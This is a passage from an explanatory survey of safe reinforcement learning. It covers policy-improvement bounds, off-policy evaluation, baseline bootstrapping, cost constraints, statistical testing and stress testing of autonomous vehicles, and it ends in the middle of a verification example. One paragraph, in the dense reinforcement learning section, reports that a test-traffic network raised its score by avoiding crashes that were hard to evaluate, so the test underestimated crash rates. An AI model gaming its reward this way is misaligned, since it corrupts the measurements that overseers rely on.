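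For γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, the penalty constant is C = 4 × 0.99 / 0.01² = 39,600. Suppose the current policy chooses between two actions with equal probability, and in every state one has an advantage of 1 and the other of −1. This is as favourable as a two-action problem can be within these limits. Moving a probability x to the better action raises L by 2x / (1 − γ) = 200x. The KL divergence is about 2x², so the penalty is about 79,200x². The bound guarantees an improvement only when x is below about 0.0025, so a single guaranteed update can raise the better action's probability from 50 percent to no more than about 50.25 percent.

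Schulman and colleagues call such steps "prohibitively small". Their practical algorithm, TRPO, still limits how much each update changes the policy, but it makes three simplifications that give up the guarantee. It replaces the penalty with a fixed limit on the divergence, which was 0.01 in the robot experiments. It applies that limit to the average over visited states rather than to the worst state. It also ignores errors in the estimated advantages.

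In the two-action example, a limit of 0.01 lets the probability of the better action rise from 50 to about 57 percent. L rises by about 14 and the penalty is 396, so the bound guarantees only that the return will fall by no more than 382. No update could lower the return by more than 1 / (1 − γ) = 100 in this example, so the bound rules nothing out.

TRPO nevertheless learned to control simulated swimming, hopping and walking robots, while a similar method with a fixed penalty on policy change failed to make the hopper or walker move forward. Schulman and colleagues report that TRPO "tends to give monotonic improvement". However, their robot results are averages over five training runs, and an average can hide a collapse in a single run. They ran each variant only once on each of seven Atari games.

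Later theory narrowed the gap between the bound and the algorithm. *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) derives a bound that uses the average divergence, as TRPO does. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, give the most that one trust-region update can lose:

loss ≤ √(2D) × γε / (1 − γ)²

where D is the limit on the average divergence and ε is defined as in Kakade and Langford's bound. With D = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, this comes to 1,400, again far more than any policy could lose. Such results explain why limiting change is a sensible way to train, but an assurance argument could not use the number. The reasoning is still in use: *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization* (2026) takes the same bound as its starting point for training language-model agents.

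### Attempts to restore the guarantee

Zhu and colleagues point out that the earlier bounds are hard to calculate in practice, because they require quantities such as the largest difference between two policies in any state, which means searching every state. They also cite experiments in which following the theory exactly neither reduced oscillation nor improved performance, even on simple problems.

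Their own method penalizes the reward for moving away from the previous policy, which puts a known limit on the distance between successive policies, so no search is needed. A forerunner of the method, described in Zhu and Matsubara's *Ensuring Monotonic Policy Improvement in Entropy-regularized Value-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020), blends each updated policy with the current one before deploying it, and can reject the update altogether if its estimated advantage is negative. Both papers simplify the derivation by assuming that the value estimates contain no error. Zhu and colleagues explain how to include the error, but concede that its upper limit is hard to choose in large problems. This is a serious gap, because errors in value estimates are a main cause of oscillation.

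Eshwar, Thoppe and colleagues, in *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration Beyond the Tabular Case*, make the same objection to the whole family, including TRPO and PPO. The guarantee of conservative policy iteration assumes accurate values for every state and action, which an approximate estimator cannot provide. Their method, Reliable Policy Iteration, changes the evaluation step to compute a lower bound on the true values instead of the closest estimate. The bound for each state and action must be at most the expected next reward plus the discounted bound for the next state and action, and at least the previous bound. Applying the first condition repeatedly shows that the bound never exceeds the true value.

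The policy's return can still fall even though the floor never does. An update might replace a policy whose return is 8 and floor is 5 with one whose return is 6 and floor is 5.5. An operator who had already deployed the first policy would call that a regression. For deep networks, *Reliable Critics* (Eshwar, Gopalan and colleagues, 2025) replaces the strict conditions with a penalty for breaking them, so the proof no longer strictly applies. In the paper's tests, on tasks such as inventory control and balancing a pole, the estimates still stayed below the true returns.

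In *Deep SPI*, Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025) use a world model, a learned model of how the environment responds to actions. They prove that updates improve the policy monotonically if they stay within a defined neighbourhood of the current one, and they relate the model's prediction errors to the quality of what the network has learned. On 57 Atari games, their algorithm matched or exceeded strong alternatives, including PPO. Restricting updates therefore need not reduce performance, but a policy can reach a good final score even if some updates made it worse.

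### Estimating a new policy's return from old records

An operator who runs an untested policy to find out whether it beats the baseline is already taking the risk that the test is meant to prevent. Off-policy evaluation uses records of the old policy instead. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval* (Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues, 2026), a paper on music recommendation, describes three methods.

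When the tank started a minute at 57 °C, the old policy chose half power with probability 0.8 and full power with probability 0.2. The new policy swaps these probabilities. Half power earns −3 and full power earns −2, so the new policy's true expected reward for that minute is 0.8 × (−2) + 0.2 × (−3) = −2.2.

The direct method fits a model to the records and calculates what the new policy would earn according to the model:

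J_DM = average over starting states of V̂(s₀)

where V̂ is the model's value for a state under the new policy. If the model wrongly predicts −2.5 for full power, the estimate is −2.6. The model is likely to be worst for actions that the old policy seldom took, and the new policy may take them often.

Importance weighting needs no model of the tank. It multiplies each recorded reward by a weight that reflects how much likelier the new policy was to take the recorded actions:

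J_IW = average over runs of Σₜ γᵗ·wₜ·rₜ

where wₜ is the product of the ratios π_new(a|s) / π_old(a|s) for every step up to t. In the example, full power has a weight of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4 and half power a weight of 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. If 20 of 100 records show full power, the estimate is (20 × 4 × (−2) + 80 × 0.25 × (−3)) / 100 = −2.2, which is exactly right. If chance makes it 26 records, the estimate is −2.64.

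The doubly robust estimator starts from the model's prediction and uses the weighted records to correct it:

J_DR = average over runs of Σₜ γᵗ·[wₜ₋₁·V̂(sₜ) + wₜ·(rₜ − Q̂(sₜ, aₜ))]

Q̂ is the model's value for the recorded action, and the weight before the first step is 1. In the example, each full-power record adds a correction of 4 × (−2 + 2.5) = 2, and the half-power records add nothing because the model's values for them are correct.

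| Method | Estimate with 20 full-power records in 100 | Estimate with 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct method | −2.60 | −2.60 |
| Importance weighting | −2.20 | −2.64 |
| Doubly robust | −2.20 | −2.08 |
| True value | −2.20 | −2.20 |

The doubly robust estimate is unbiased if either the weights or the model is correct, but it can be biased if both are wrong. To get the weights right, engineers need to know the probabilities with which the old policy acted, and they often have to estimate these. The old policy must also have had some chance of taking every action that the new one might take. An ordinary thermostat always does the same thing at the same temperature, so its records contain no other actions to reweight.

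Over many steps, the weights can become very large. Suppose that for ten steps the new policy always takes an action that the old policy took half the time. The ratio at each step is 2, so a run that matches the new policy throughout has a weight of 2¹⁰ = 1,024. On average, only one recorded run in 1,024 will match, and the final reward of every other run gets a weight of 0. There is about a 38 percent chance that none of a thousand runs will match, and the estimate of the final reward will then be 0, whatever its true value. Because the tank's rewards are never above 0, the new policy would get the highest possible score. At 20 steps the weight passes a million, and a tank controller that acts every minute takes 1,440 steps a day.

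Laroche and colleagues cite a proof that policy improvement based on importance weighting needs an amount of data that grows exponentially with the number of steps. Doubly robust estimation uses the same weights, so a good model reduces the problem without removing it. *Learning Multi-Agent Orchestration* (2026) notes that cumulative weights can increase the variance, which then requires a larger validation sample. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) avoids weights by selecting whole recorded runs that incurred no safety cost and training a policy to imitate them. This works only if the records contain such runs, which made up between 9 and 52 percent of the data in the paper's benchmarks.

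Records can also mislead because, as Rawat explains, reading them causally requires assumptions that the evaluation formulas do not supply. If a caretaker turns up the heater whenever guests are due, and nobody records the guests, the records will show extra heating followed by colder water. They would produce an estimate that heating cools the tank, and more records of the same kind would only make that estimate appear more certain.

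### Accepting a policy only when a lower bound beats the baseline

A single estimate of a new policy's return is not enough to justify a release, because it may be high by luck. *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) gives a method for calculating a lower confidence bound on that return without running the policy. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (2015), by the same researchers, turns the bound into an acceptance rule. The user chooses a minimum performance and an error probability δ, and the algorithm returns a policy that performs below the minimum with probability at most δ. Setting the minimum to the baseline's performance gives the rule this view requires.

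The procedure uses one part of the records to find a candidate and another part to test it. Suppose the baseline's return is −10 and the weighted returns from 100 test records of the candidate have a mean of −8 and a standard deviation of 15. A one-sided t-test at δ = 0.05 gives a lower bound of −8 − 1.66 × 15 / √100 = −10.5, so the operator keeps the baseline. With 400 test records and the same mean and standard deviation, the bound is about −9.2, and the operator accepts the candidate.

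*Diverse Exploration for Fast and Safe Policy Improvement* (2018) describes three ways to get the bound. The first is a concentration inequality, which mathematically limits how far an average can be from the true value. The second is the t-test, which assumes that averages follow a bell curve, and the third is the bootstrap, which estimates the uncertainty by resampling the records. Weighted returns often include a few enormous values, which make all confidence intervals hard to estimate and the bell curve assumption doubtful. For this reason, Thomas and colleagues call policies that pass only the t-test "semi-safe".

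Their 2015 experiments showed that the idea could work, but on problems much smaller than most industrial ones: a 4 × 4 grid, the standard problem of driving a car up a hill, and a digital marketing task with real data. The error probability also applies to only one decision at a time. In *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (2017), Thomas corrected the limit for k rounds from 2δ to kδ, which reaches 1 after 20 rounds at δ = 0.05.

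Recent work keeps the same rule and tries to make it less wasteful. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) trains a policy for yes-or-no decisions that may abstain when the data favour neither answer, and uses the baseline's choice in those cases. In more than 2,000 repetitions on synthetic data, it returned a policy worse than the baseline at most 5 percent of the time. *Learning Multi-Agent Orchestration* calculates two lower bounds for each of several possible updates, uses the higher of the two, and keeps the old policy if none is positive. It also makes δ smaller each round so that its total over all rounds stays limited.

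*Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (2024) applies the rule to automated driving by adopting a candidate policy when the lower bound on the candidate's performance exceeds the current policy's estimated performance on the same test data. This treats the current policy's estimate as exact. If that estimate is too low, the test is easier for the candidate to pass.

### Keeping the baseline's action where data are thin

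An acceptance test can reject a whole policy because little is known about a few states. Laroche and colleagues proposed safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB), which makes the decision separately for each state and action. It counts how often each action appears in the records for each state. If the count is below a threshold, N∧, the new policy must take that action with the same probability as the baseline, and it gives all the remaining probability to the best of the well-recorded actions.

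Suppose the records contain 600 minutes at 57 °C, and the baseline switched the heater off in 6 of them, used half power in 414 and used full power in 180. With a threshold of 50, there are too few records of switching off to judge that action. SPIBB therefore keeps the baseline's 1 percent probability of switching off and gives the other 99 percent to full power, which has a higher estimated value than half power. At 40 °C, which the records never reach, it copies the baseline completely. This directly addresses the risk that retraining on a year of ordinary days will spoil a policy's handling of a power cut.

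The theory behind SPIBB shows how much data a formal guarantee needs. An earlier theorem, which Laroche and colleagues build on, allows unrestricted optimization if every state and action appears at least

N = (8V² / (ζ²(1 − γ)²)) × ln(2·|X|·|A|·2^|X| / δ)

times. V is the largest possible size of a return, ζ is the loss that the operator is willing to tolerate, and |X| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. For a 5 × 5 grid with four actions, with V = 1, ζ = 0.1, γ = 0.95 and δ = 0.05, N is about 8.2 million, or 820 million records in all. SPIBB lets some pairs fall short by freezing them at the baseline, but the guarantee for the rest has a similar form. A threshold low enough to allow much improvement therefore gives a weak guarantee.

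The experiments were more encouraging than the theory. Laroche and colleagues generated a random set of records, trained a policy on it, and measured the policy's true performance, repeating this 100,000 times. They judged each method by its average result and by the average of its worst 1 percent of results. In randomly generated problems, SPIBB did better than existing algorithms on both measures. A looser variant, which can reduce the probability of an action with few records but not increase it, has no guarantee of safe improvement. It was still safer than the original in the experiments, presumably because it can drop actions that look bad.

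Results from competing methods show how hard it is to satisfy a formal test. High-confidence policy improvement performed best at δ = 0.9, which allows the new policy to be worse up to nine times in ten. In two other methods, every policy failed the safety test, so Laroche and colleagues reported the performance of policies that the methods would have rejected.

SPIBB's data requirements grow more slowly as runs get longer, because the bound on its loss grows in proportion to the planning horizon if the range of returns stays fixed. But the proof applies to problems with a finite number of states that engineers can count, and the neural network version has to estimate how familiar a state is. Later researchers have tried to reduce the amount of data needed. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) uses known structure in the environment to get more from each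 record. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines safe improvement with a shield that restricts unsafe actions, but still describes the amount of data needed for a guarantee as substantial.

### Rare harms, wrong rewards and changed conditions

All these guarantees concern expected return, so a dangerous policy can satisfy them. The tank policy that overheats the water for an hour on one day in a thousand would easily beat a safe baseline that stays at 59 °C. A hundred days of test data have a 90 percent chance of containing no scalding day. Collecting more data would not change the decision, because the dangerous policy does have the higher average return, which is all the rule requires.

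An average improvement can also hide losses in particular states. Schulman and colleagues note that an update is certain to help if its expected advantage is at least zero in every state, but that estimation errors usually make it negative in some states. Users who depend on those states get a worse system even though the guarantee of average improvement still holds.

Changing which states the average covers partly answers this objection. Kakade and Langford chose their starting states because the ordinary return is insensitive to states that the policy rarely reaches. An engineer with a simulator could start half the runs with water at 68 °C, so that a slow reaction to overheating would lower the score noticeably. This helps only with dangers that somebody has thought of and the simulator reproduces. SPIBB offers some protection against other dangers because the new policy does what the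 baseline did wherever records are scarce, but it also repeats the baseline's mistakes there.

A wrong reward is a harder problem, because monotonic improvement in the return does not guarantee improvement in what the owner cares about. If the tank's reward ignores wear on the heater's switch, each update in a series can raise the return slightly while making the heater switch on and off more often. Every update passes, even though each one makes the heater fail sooner.

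The guarantees also depend on the policy running in the same environment that produced the records. Limescale on the heater changes that environment. A policy that beat the baseline with a clean heater may do worse than the baseline with a scaled one, but SPIBB would still count old records the same as new ones. Operators can repeat the comparison on recent data, but they must first collect enough records under the changed conditions, and until they do, the accepted policy runs without a valid guarantee.

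### Separate limits on safety costs

The most direct reply to the problem of rare harms is to stop asking one number to represent both performance and safety. In a constrained Markov decision process, the policy maximizes its return subject to limits on separate costs:

maximize J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

J_C is the expected total of a safety cost, and d is its limit. For the tank, the cost could be 1 for every minute above 70 °C. Better temperature control could then no longer make up for scalding. The heater's switch could have its own cost and limit. Adding costs and limits in this way deals with at least the omissions that engineers recognize.

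Achiam and colleagues built this into the trust-region method. Their algorithm, Constrained Policy Optimization, estimates how each possible update would affect the return and the costs, then chooses the best update that appears to stay within every cost limit. In simulated robot tasks, it raised rewards while enforcing the constraints. The theory allows each update to exceed a limit by up to √(2D) × γε / (1 − γ)², where ε now refers to the cost. With the same numbers as before, that is 1,400, even though the discounted total cannot exceed 100 when each step costs at most 1. As with TRPO, the experiments support the method much better than the bound does.

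The limits also apply to expected costs. An hour of scalding water every thousand days averages 0.06 minutes a day, so the dangerous tank policy would satisfy a limit of 0.1 minutes a day. A limit of zero would exclude it, because costs that are never negative average zero only if they are always zero. But no finite set of records can establish that an expected cost is exactly zero, and an algorithm that satisfies its limits only approximately cannot guarantee an expected cost of zero.

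Other researchers combine cost limits with stronger evidence. *Multi-Objective SPIBB* (Satija, Thomas and colleagues, 2021) adds safety constraints to baseline bootstrapping. *Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Anytime Safety Guarantees via Robust Safe Gradient Flow* (2025) aims to satisfy constraints throughout training, and shows that its estimates approach the true values as the number of recorded runs grows. Both methods still depend on engineers specifying the right costs, and on records with enough information about the events those costs are meant to prevent.

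## The view that testing the finished policy is enough

Supporters of testing would judge only the finished policy, not the training process. For the same input, a frozen policy always gives the same action, or the same probabilities over actions. Two tank controllers with identical parameters therefore behave identically, even if one came from a smooth training run and the other from a run that oscillated for weeks. Training can affect the water in the tank only through those parameters, and engineers can measure their effect by running the policy.

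This approach avoids the main difficulties of guaranteeing every update. A tester doesn't need a tight bound on how much an update can worsen the policy, or an explanation of why the Tetris scores collapsed. Tests can also measure harm directly, for example by counting the days when the water exceeds 70 °C, whereas the guarantees for updates mostly concern expected return.

Testers also don't need access to the policy's internals. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, propose that independent organizations test automated cars as black boxes, observing only how they drive. They compare part of their test to the human driving test, which doesn't consider how candidates practised.

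### How many trials a claim needs

Suppose an engineer wants to claim that the tank's policy overheats the water on fewer than 1 day in 1,000. Each trial is one simulated day, and p is the probability of failure in a trial. If trials are independent, the chance that n of them all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95 percent confidence, a policy that fails exactly 1 day in 1,000 must have at most a 5 percent chance of passing:

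0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 = 2,994.2

The engineer therefore needs 2,995 trials without a failure. A policy with a higher failure rate would be even less likely to pass them all. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the required number of trials is roughly 3/p.

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free trials for 95% confidence | For 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
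| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 1 in 1 million | about 3.0 million | about 4.6 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | about 3.0 billion | about 4.6 billion |

The 95 percent figure measures how rarely the test passes a bad policy. A policy that passes doesn't necessarily have a 95 percent chance of being safe, because that chance also depends on how likely it was to be safe before the test.

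A good policy can also fail the test. One that overheats the water on 1 day in 10,000, ten times better than required, still has a 26 percent chance of at least one failure in 2,995 trials. The engineer can't ignore that failure and start again with the same policy. A test that allows one failure needs about 4,740 trials, and the engineer has to choose it in advance. Retraining the policy to remove the fault produces a different policy, so the engineer has to start the trials again from zero.

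For driving, the amount of testing required soon becomes impractical. *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (2025) calculates the mileage needed to show that a vehicle has at most 7.1 failures per billion miles. Showing this with 95 percent confidence takes about 422 million failure-free miles, and a safety factor of 2 raises that to 844 million. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need nearly 39 years to cover 844 million miles.

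### Searching for failures

Most random trials of a good policy end without a failure, so researchers have looked for ways to find failures sooner. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes three goals: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure.

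Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely failure. A second learner controls the policy's surroundings. For the tank, it might choose the inflow temperature, hot water demand and thermometer error at each minute. In *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020), the simulator outputs how likely each choice was and whether a failure occurred, and the learner's reward depends on both. The learner can be a standard reinforcement learning algorithm such as TRPO. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) reports that deep reinforcement learning found more likely failures than a tree search did, and found them more efficiently.

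*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes tests on a prototype of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of possible mid-air collisions. The tests found several categories of near-collision, which the researchers reported to the developers, and the results contributed to the system's certification case. A variant of the method searches for failures relative to a baseline, here the older system TCAS, so it is useful for finding regressions between versions.

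However, adaptive stress testing doesn't estimate a failure rate. If the most likely route to failure has a probability of 1 in a million, it may be the only route or one of a thousand with similar probabilities. Finding no failure is also weak evidence of safety. In *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, Koren and Kochenderfer (2020) explain that a learner rewarded for likely events may stick to ordinary ones and never cause a failure. Engineers usually guide it with a hint, such as the distance between a car and a pedestrian. Koren and Kochenderfer used a different search algorithm to find failures without such hints, in scenarios where other reinforcement learning methods could not find them.

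Importance sampling does estimate a rate, using the same kind of weights as off-policy evaluation. The tester makes dangerous conditions more common than they really are, then gives each failure less weight to compensate:

estimated failure rate = (1/N) × Σ wᵢ·Fᵢ, with wᵢ = p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

Fᵢ is 1 if trial i fails and 0 otherwise. The probability of that trial's conditions is p in real use and q in the test. Suppose the tank's thermometer sticks on 1 day in 10,000, and the policy overheats the water on a tenth of those days and no others, so the true failure rate is 1 in 100,000. The tester makes the thermometer stick in half of 1,000 trials and sees about 50 failures. Each failure has a weight of p / q = 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimate is 50 × 0.0002 / 1,000, or 1 in 100,000. Random trials would have to cover about 5 million days to produce 50 failures.

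Testers can choose which data to collect, unlike in off-policy evaluation, but their test must still give every possible failure some chance of occurring. If a jammed valve can also cause scalding and the test never includes one, more trials will make the estimate more precise, but it will still leave out the scalding that jammed valves cause.

*Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) addresses the known problem of importance sampling weights varying too much over long runs. Its method learns which disturbances to apply in each state. On four test systems, it estimated failure probabilities more accurately than random trials and existing importance sampling methods.

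Another approach is to fit a surrogate, a statistical model that predicts where the policy fails. Moss and colleagues place each new trial where the surrogate is uncertain, on the predicted boundary between success and failure, or inside a predicted failure region. They then apply importance sampling to the surrogate, which takes almost no compute to run.

They used this method on a neural network that detects runways, varying the aircraft's distance and angle of approach. The work supplemented the US certification process for an autonomous cargo aircraft. A few well-placed trials can cover the domain when only two quantities vary. A traffic scenario has many more, and the surrogate could miss a small failure region between the points tested.

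| Method | Estimates a failure rate? | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Random trials | Yes | Too few trials may contain no failures |
| Adaptive stress testing | No, it gives examples | The search may miss failures that exist |
| Importance sampling | Yes | The test may leave out a type of failure |
| Surrogate model | Yes, through the model | The model may miss a failure region |

Finding more failures doesn't always make a system much safer. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) cites an old study of IBM software in which over 60 percent of faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation. The paper also shows that neither random driving nor chosen scenarios is always better at finding faults.

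For example, suppose a fault affects one of ten scenario types and causes a failure in 2 percent of trials of that type. Dividing 1,000 trials equally among the types gives this one 100 trials, which have an 87 percent chance of revealing the fault. If the 1,000 trials are instead sampled at random from real driving, the chance depends on how common the type is. It is 18 percent if the type makes up 1 percent of driving, and almost 100 percent if it makes up half.

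### The dense reinforcement learning study

Importance sampling is hard to apply to driving because a tester must decide what every nearby vehicle does at every moment. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to make part of that decision. The learned policy controlled the surrounding traffic, while the car under test used conventional planning and control software. The method would also work for testing a learned driving policy.

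The simulated traffic usually behaves like human drivers in recorded data. At selected moments, one vehicle may make a hostile manoeuvre, such as cutting in, with a probability set by the network. If human drivers would do this 1 time in 10,000 and the network makes it happen half the time, a resulting crash has a weight of 0.0002, the ratio of the two probabilities (0.0001/0.5). Because the network rarely intervenes, few ratios are multiplied together and the variance stays manageable.

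Training such a network is difficult because crashes are so rare that almost all the data contain nothing to learn from. "Dense" learning discards the states in which no manoeuvre would change the chance of a crash, then connects the remaining states as if they were consecutive. In an experiment where the only goal was to cause crashes, this removed 99.3 percent of time steps. The network then learned to cause crashes, while ordinary deep reinforcement learning made no progress. Feng and colleagues prove that discarding these states doesn't bias the direction of learning, but in practice they identify the states with an approximate measure of crash risk.

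The network's reward penalizes crashes with large weights because large weights make the crash-rate estimate noisy. A run without a crash gets no penalty, so when the network learned from runs it had generated itself, it could improve its score by avoiding crashes that were hard to evaluate. The resulting test underestimated the crash rate. The researchers solved this by collecting training data with a separate, fixed policy that made hostile manoeuvres 1 percent of the time.

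To measure the acceleration, they counted the trials needed for a margin of error of 30 percent of the crash rate. At 90 percent confidence, random trials need about 30/p:

1.645 × √(p/n) ≤ 0.3p, so n ≥ (1.645 / 0.3)² / p ≈ 30/p

On a simulated 400-metre stretch of two-lane highway, the crash rate was 1.58 × 10⁻⁷ per trial, so testing in ordinary traffic would take 190 million trials. Testing with the trained traffic took 91,000 on average, about 2,100 times fewer. Before weighting, crashes in the trained traffic were about 20,000 times as frequent as in ordinary traffic. The weighted results agreed with those from 234 million ordinary trials on the types and severity of crashes. Across seven highway settings, the method needed between 940 and 2,300 times fewer trials than ordinary testing.

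The largest claimed acceleration, about 100,000 times, comes from tests on two real tracks in Michigan. A Lincoln car running Autoware, an open-source driving system, needed 156 tests on a highway track and 117 on an urban one. The calculated figures for ordinary traffic were 25 million and 21 million. The researchers used a simpler model of human driving for the track tests because the full model would still have required around 10,000 laps. The 100,000-fold figure therefore doesn't apply to the more realistic traffic.

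The other vehicles on the track were virtual. A radio link sent their positions to the car, which located itself with a detailed map and precise satellite positioning. The tests therefore checked planning, steering and braking on a real vehicle, but not whether its sensors could detect other traffic. The study also left out weather, and the tests couldn't show whether the estimated crash rate matched the rate the car would have on public roads.

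### What followed

*Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024) describes the rarity of dangerous events as a general obstacle to ensuring the safety of cars that use deep learning. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) uses dense reinforcement learning to create adaptive test environments. Mcity, the University of Michigan's test facility, announced that outside researchers would be able to run similar tests remotely. *TeraSim* (2025) presents a simulator that can produce chains of unlikely events to expose failures specific to each driving system.

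Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, used that simulator to test a newer version of Autoware. From about 3,500 trials, they estimated a rate of 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the rate for human drivers. They also found a fault that nobody had been looking for. If another car entered a small roundabout at a particular position relative to the Autoware car, the software tried to replan its path and got stuck. The developers fixed the fault after the researchers reported it.

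The researchers also tested 14 basic skills, such as following another car and responding to pedestrians, and Autoware passed 6. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also reports 6 passes out of 14, but only four of the passes are the same. In the 2025 results, Autoware failed at responding to cars that cut in and passed at turning left across traffic, and in the 2026 results these were reversed. The number of test cases for both skills had also changed, so the two totals don't reliably show whether the software improved.

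### Situations the tests leave out

Critics object that a measured failure rate applies only to the mix of conditions in the tests. Zhao and colleagues write the overall rate as

θ = θ₁·Op₁ + θ₂·Op₂ + …

where θᵢ is the failure rate in one type of situation and Opᵢ is how often that situation occurs in use. Suppose the tank's policy fails on 0.05 percent of ordinary days and 10 percent of days with a power cut. If power cuts affect 0.2 percent of days, the overall rate is 0.07 percent, below the limit of 1 in 1,000. In a town where they affect 2 percent of days, the same policy fails on 0.25 percent of days. If the testers never thought of power cuts, the formula has no term for them.

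Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process (RLQP)*, report that a learned drone navigation policy succeeded in 100 percent of tests under normal conditions, 90 percent with a new type of obstacle and 55 percent in heavy wind. Adding wind to the training raised the success rate in heavy wind to 95 percent. Testers can reply that testing revealed the weakness and that an operator could have forbidden flights in heavy wind, but both depended on someone thinking to test in wind.

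Testers also reply that interactive simulators create situations nobody wrote down, as the roundabout fault showed. Liu and colleagues (2026, Part I) cite a finding that more than 90 percent of crashes involving automated vehicles happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. If so, thorough testing in ordinary traffic would reveal many of the failures that matter. However, a simulator can only recombine what its designers put in, so one without floods can't show how a car behaves in a flood.

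### Trials that repeat one another

The figure of 2,995 also assumes independent trials. If an engineer counted each minute of the tank's operation as a trial, 2,995 successes would cover just over two days, probably with similar weather and demand throughout. Counting whole days instead helps only if conditions differ from day to day. If the simulator replays the same 100 days about 30 times and the policy responds identically each time, there are only 100 independent trials, which can rule out only failure rates above about 3 percent.

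In 2026, Liu and colleagues tested Autoware on 40 car-following cases, running each three times without a collision. If the 120 runs are independent, they rule out a collision rate above 2.5 percent for that mix of cases, at 95 percent confidence. If the three runs of each case are nearly identical, they amount to only about 40 trials, and the limit rises to about 7 percent.

Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, say that successive decisions by a car's safety monitor are at best approximately independent. They recommend checking how far a conclusion depends on assuming independence. They also show that if a log records that the monitor failed, but not whether it missed a danger or raised a false alarm, even an analyst who tries to be cautious may reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion.

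### Failures of the simulator

Some simulated failures would never happen in reality, and engineers may waste time fixing them. Zhao and colleagues consider it far worse for a simulator to miss a real hazard. Testers therefore compare simulated results with real ones. In the Autoware work, simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 for real drivers in Michigan. This supports the traffic model, but it doesn't show that the simulator reproduces how Autoware's sensors and brakes behave.

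Track tests can check some of this, but usually only a few are run. Liu and colleagues ran ten cases with a Tesla using its Full Self-Driving software, and the car passed them all. They presented this as a demonstration of the method. Statistically, ten successes rule out only failure rates above about 26 percent.

### Staged release and monitoring

Testers can accept that no test before release is complete and still limit the harm from what it missed. In staged release, a few users receive the policy first, and the operator expands its use as evidence accumulates. If every failure rate seemed equally likely before testing, then after n successes the chance that the next m trials all succeed is

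(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

After 2,995 successful days, the chance that the next 30 will all succeed is 99 percent, which might justify installing the policy in one home for a month. Installing it in 100 homes for a month adds 3,000 days, and the chance that all of those succeed is only 50 percent. Salako and Muhammad describe a version of this idea called "confidence bootstrapping", which replaces the assumption about prior likelihood with more cautious ones and calculates how much use the evidence supports at each stage.

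Monitoring can eventually provide evidence that would be too expensive to get from testing. With 10,000 tanks in use, an operator can collect 3 million failure-free days in about 300 days, enough to rule out a failure rate of 1 in a million. But if the true rate is 1 in a million, about three people's water will overheat in that time. Monitoring is therefore easier to defend when failures are minor, or when near misses give a warning before anyone is hurt.

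Updates create a further difficulty because, strictly, each one restarts the count of safe operation. Salako and Muhammad describe methods for counting an earlier version's safe operation towards a new one, but some of these assume that the update was an improvement. An operator who relies on that assumption needs a reason to believe it, so how the new policy was produced matters again.

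## The view that safety limits must be proved or enforced

Tests can miss a rare failure, and every update restarts the count of safe operation. Critics of relying on tests therefore want safety to rest on something other than a count of successful trials. Some would bar the use of any policy until engineers have proved that it cannot break a stated limit. Others would let an unproven policy run, but only inside limits that a simpler, trusted mechanism enforces.

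A thermometer reading between 69 and 71 °C can take infinitely many values, which a proof can cover but trials cannot. However, a proof applies to only one set of network parameters, so engineers have to repeat it after each retraining. With enforcement, such as a cut-out switch that reliably turns the tank's heater off in time, the operator can replace the policy without redoing the safety analysis. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* that with this kind of enforcement, safety does not depend on how good the learned controller is.

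### Proving a property of a single decision

Marzari and colleagues describe one-step verification using the policy f, a set X of inputs and a set Y of forbidden outputs. The policy fails verification if f(x) is in Y for at least one x in X. For the tank, X could be all readings from 69 to 71 °C, and Y could be all outputs that turn the heater on.

Suppose the tank's policy is a network with two hidden neurons, each of which passes on a positive number and replaces a negative one with zero. For a reading T, it calculates

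h₁ = max(0, T − 55)

h₂ = max(0, T − 66)

power = 100 − 10h₁ + 9h₂

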